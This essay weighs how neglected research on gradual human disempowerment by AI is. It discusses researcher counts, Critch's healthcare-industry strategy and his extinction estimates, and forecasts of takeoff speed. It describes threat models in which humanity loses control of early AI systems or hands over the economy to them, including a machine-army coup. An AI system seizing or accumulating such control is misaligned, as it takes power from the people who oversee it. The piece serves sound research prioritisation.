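| Change to the example | How much more a unit is worth on bargaining power than on the product |
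|---|---|
| None | 500 times |
| Firms' opposition cancels 90% of what the work achieves | 50 times |
| Each unit of product work also does 1% of a unit's work on bargaining power | 45 times |
| Other people will raise the work on bargaining power to 100 units anyway | 10 times |

The last change matters because how neglected a problem is depends partly on the work it will attract later. If layoffs anger voters, unions and political parties may take up the problem without help from AI safety researchers. If that happens and firms also cancel 90% of the effect, the advantage disappears.

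Logarithmic returns may also describe a very small field poorly. The formula implies that the first bit of work is almost infinitely valuable, but two isolated researchers may achieve little until they have data, colleagues and readers in government.

### How many people work on it?

Real figures are much rougher. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing any kind of risk from AI. Its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* says that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and only tens on each of many other AI risks. It does not single out gradual disempowerment, but the profile of that problem suggests a similarly small field.

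The 80,000 Hours profile of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues gives no headcount or budget for work on the problem. It names four organisations where people might be able to do relevant research: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which led the original paper; Forethought Research; Rethink Priorities; and Coefficient Giving, which is also 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The list is a poor basis for a count because it omits RAND, where Moon and Boudreaux work on measuring human control.

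If 30 people worked on gradual disempowerment and 1,000 on alignment and control, one more person would add about 33 times as much value to the smaller field as to the larger one. This assumes logarithmic returns and that the two problems are equally important and tractable. The ratio was 500 in the invented example because the smaller field started with only 2 units of work.

The number also depends on who counts as working on the problem. Labour economists who measure AI's effects on young workers, political scientists who study oil states and lawyers who write rules for automated decisions all produce knowledge relevant to gradual disempowerment, though few would describe their work that way. If their contribution were equivalent to 300 people working on the problem, the advantage would shrink from 33 to about 3. A newcomer would then do better to look for questions these fields neglect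 than to assume the whole subject is neglected.

Money is even harder to track. 80,000 Hours gives philanthropic totals for climate change ($6–10 billion a year) and pandemic prevention ($1 billion), but none for gradual disempowerment. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) placed gradual disempowerment among "emerging priorities", which it described as more speculative for now but potentially critical as AI develops.

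Researchers also disagree about how to divide the subject. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post about a related 80,000 Hours profile, lists the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse among the things its author wishes people understood better. If all three are counted as one problem, more people are working on it than if each is counted separately.

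### Starting without a plan

Neglect is a weak reason to work on a problem that nobody can solve, and some problems are neglected because capable people looked at them and found nothing useful to do. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and 80,000 Hours considers it unclear which interventions would be best.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest some approaches. Researchers could develop measures of human and AI influence and agree on warning signs. Governments could require human oversight, tax AI revenue progressively and make democratic processes more robust. Developers could build AI delegates that represent people's interests and can still compete with other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues also propose research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people and AI systems in line with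 human values.

These approaches face different obstacles. Firms have a direct reason to fight a tax or an oversight rule that would make them keep staff. They have less reason to oppose research that counts how often officials override an AI system, at least until someone uses the figures to justify a rule. Companies might fund AI delegates because people would pay for a good representative, but a delegate that maximises each client's income might vote for more automation. Measurement has few determined opponents and no obvious buyer, so an extra researcher could probably add more there than in work that companies already fund.

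Technical research can also make a law easier to pass. Critch observed that legislators rarely demand something that looks impossible. Companies can dismiss a demand as unreasonable if meeting it would take ten more years of research, but this is harder once a working method exists. For example, a law requiring insurers to keep real human control over claims would be easier to defend if researchers had already shown how a small team could find and overrule the AI's worst decisions.

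Daniel Filan, another commenter, thought Critch trusted political demands too much. Established companies often shape rules to keep out competitors, and voters sometimes want to restrict an activity they know little about. A method for meeting a bad demand could therefore do harm. For example, an oversight rule that only the largest AI companies could afford might preserve some human review while concentrating ownership further.

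Work on gradual disempowerment calls for different skills from most alignment research. 80,000 Hours mentions philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science alongside machine learning. A labour historian can't easily switch to interpretability, so her realistic choice may be between gradual disempowerment and something outside AI. An engineer who is good at interpretability would give up more by switching to gradual disempowerment.

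### Critch's case for healthcare

By 2024, Critch had chosen a practical strategy, which was to work in AI healthtech. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he estimated a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability and die out as a result. He saw a further 50% chance that people would gradually hand over the economy to AI and die out later, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. That leaves a 15% chance of survival. His estimates imply that if humanity survives the early danger, the chance of gradual extinction is about 77% (50 out of 65).

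These are one person's judgements and don't come from a model that others can check. Duvenaud is also very pessimistic. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, though he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, not only extinction. Two worried researchers who have written about the same danger are not a representative sample.

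Critch's explanation also differs from Kulveit and colleagues'. He expects competition to matter, but he thinks extinction would follow because 1–10% of people would tolerate AI replacing humanity and would gain power in the process. Some might care only about short-term profit, while others might see AI as humanity's rightful successor. He based this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, of whom he thought more than 1%, and perhaps 10%, felt this way. Conversations with his colleagues are weak evidence about what people would do if extinction were close.

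Critch wants humanity to become a special interest group with industries behind it. He proposes strengthening industries that serve people and would have no purpose in a world of only machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. He contrasts them with mining, construction, utilities, freight and other industries that could keep machines running without people. A hospital company needs living patients, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for rules that keep people alive and able to pay.

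Critch considers healthcare the best choice because it helps patients now, even if the larger plan fails, and forces developers to work out how AI can look after people while respecting their consent. Progress in healthcare is also unlikely to alarm rival countries, whereas China or the United States might see the other's progress in education or entertainment as better propaganda. Critch co-founded a healthcare AI company, which gives him a financial interest in the strategy and shows an unusual willingness to act on it.

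One reader objected that fast progress would make the gradual route redundant, because AI capable enough to run an economy without people could also produce weapons that kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed that if everyone died by 2035, an early loss of control would be the most likely cause. His 50% estimate covers slower outcomes in which humanity survives that danger. But his reply doesn't show that a world with such weapons would last long enough for industries to displace people.

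The same reader asked how industries that serve people could keep their political influence without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people must keep some power. He wants to preserve the influence people now have as customers of the healthcare industry. Other readers doubted that this would work because machines can multiply much faster than people.

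In a hypothetical economy, industries that serve people produce 30 units and industries that serve machines produce 70. If the first group grows 5% a year and the second 30%, after 20 years the industries that serve people produce about 80 units, but their share of output has fallen from 30% to 0.6%.

An industry with a small share of economic output can still have political influence. Farming makes up only a percent or two of output in most rich countries, yet farmers win large subsidies. But farmers can vote and appeal to voters who like them, so their success depends on a government that still answers to citizens. Healthcare companies can also serve people without employing them. A hospital group run entirely by AI would still need living patients, so it would lobby for their survival but not for doctors' authority over treatment. Critch's plan is therefore better suited to preventing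 extinction than to keeping people in charge.

Another reader pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who strongly oppose human extinction. They may need to see the danger more clearly and agree on what to do more than they need a new lobby. AI that helps people judge evidence and compare policies could help them do both, and a gradual loss of control would leave time to use it. The argument is weaker for losses short of extinction, because many powerful people would gain from them.

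### How much weight does a gradual world deserve?

If AI is likely to leap far beyond human ability within months, preparing for a slow loss of influence is less urgent. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive are little help in judging how likely such a leap is. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Progress after that date could be fast or slow, and firms can delegate a great deal to AI before then.

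Forecasts of speed are more useful. According to 80,000 Hours, AI experts see a 40–60% chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, is broadly correct, and a 10% chance that AI will become vastly more capable than people within two years of reaching general human ability. If every intelligence explosion counts as a fast takeoff, the first estimate implies about a 40–60% chance of a gradual world. The two-year forecast implies about 90%. The 40% figure may be too low, because 80,000 Hours also describes a slower explosion, driven by the production of more chips, that would take 10–20 years instead of one.

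The two dangers can also occur together. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a gradual loss of influence followed by a sudden one, such as a coup after machines have replaced much of the army. Work that keeps citizens connected to their government could therefore help even if the outcome looks like a fast takeover.

With 30 people working on gradual disempowerment and 1,000 on alignment, one more person would add about 33 times as much value to the smaller field, all else equal. But suppose gradual disempowerment is equally likely to be 10 times or 10,000 times less tractable than alignment. The multiple is then either 3.3 or almost zero, which averages about 1.7. Suppose also that work on gradual disempowerment pays off only in a gradual world, while alignment work matters either way. A 90% chance of a gradual world reduces the average to 1.5. A 40% chance reduces it to 0.67, so the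 next person should work on alignment.

But if a small research programme could find out which level of tractability is right, it would be worth funding even at 40%. The favourable case would then have an advantage of 1.3, and in the other case people could stop. 80,000 Hours similarly concludes, without the arithmetic, that the best way to help is probably to do more research on the problem first.
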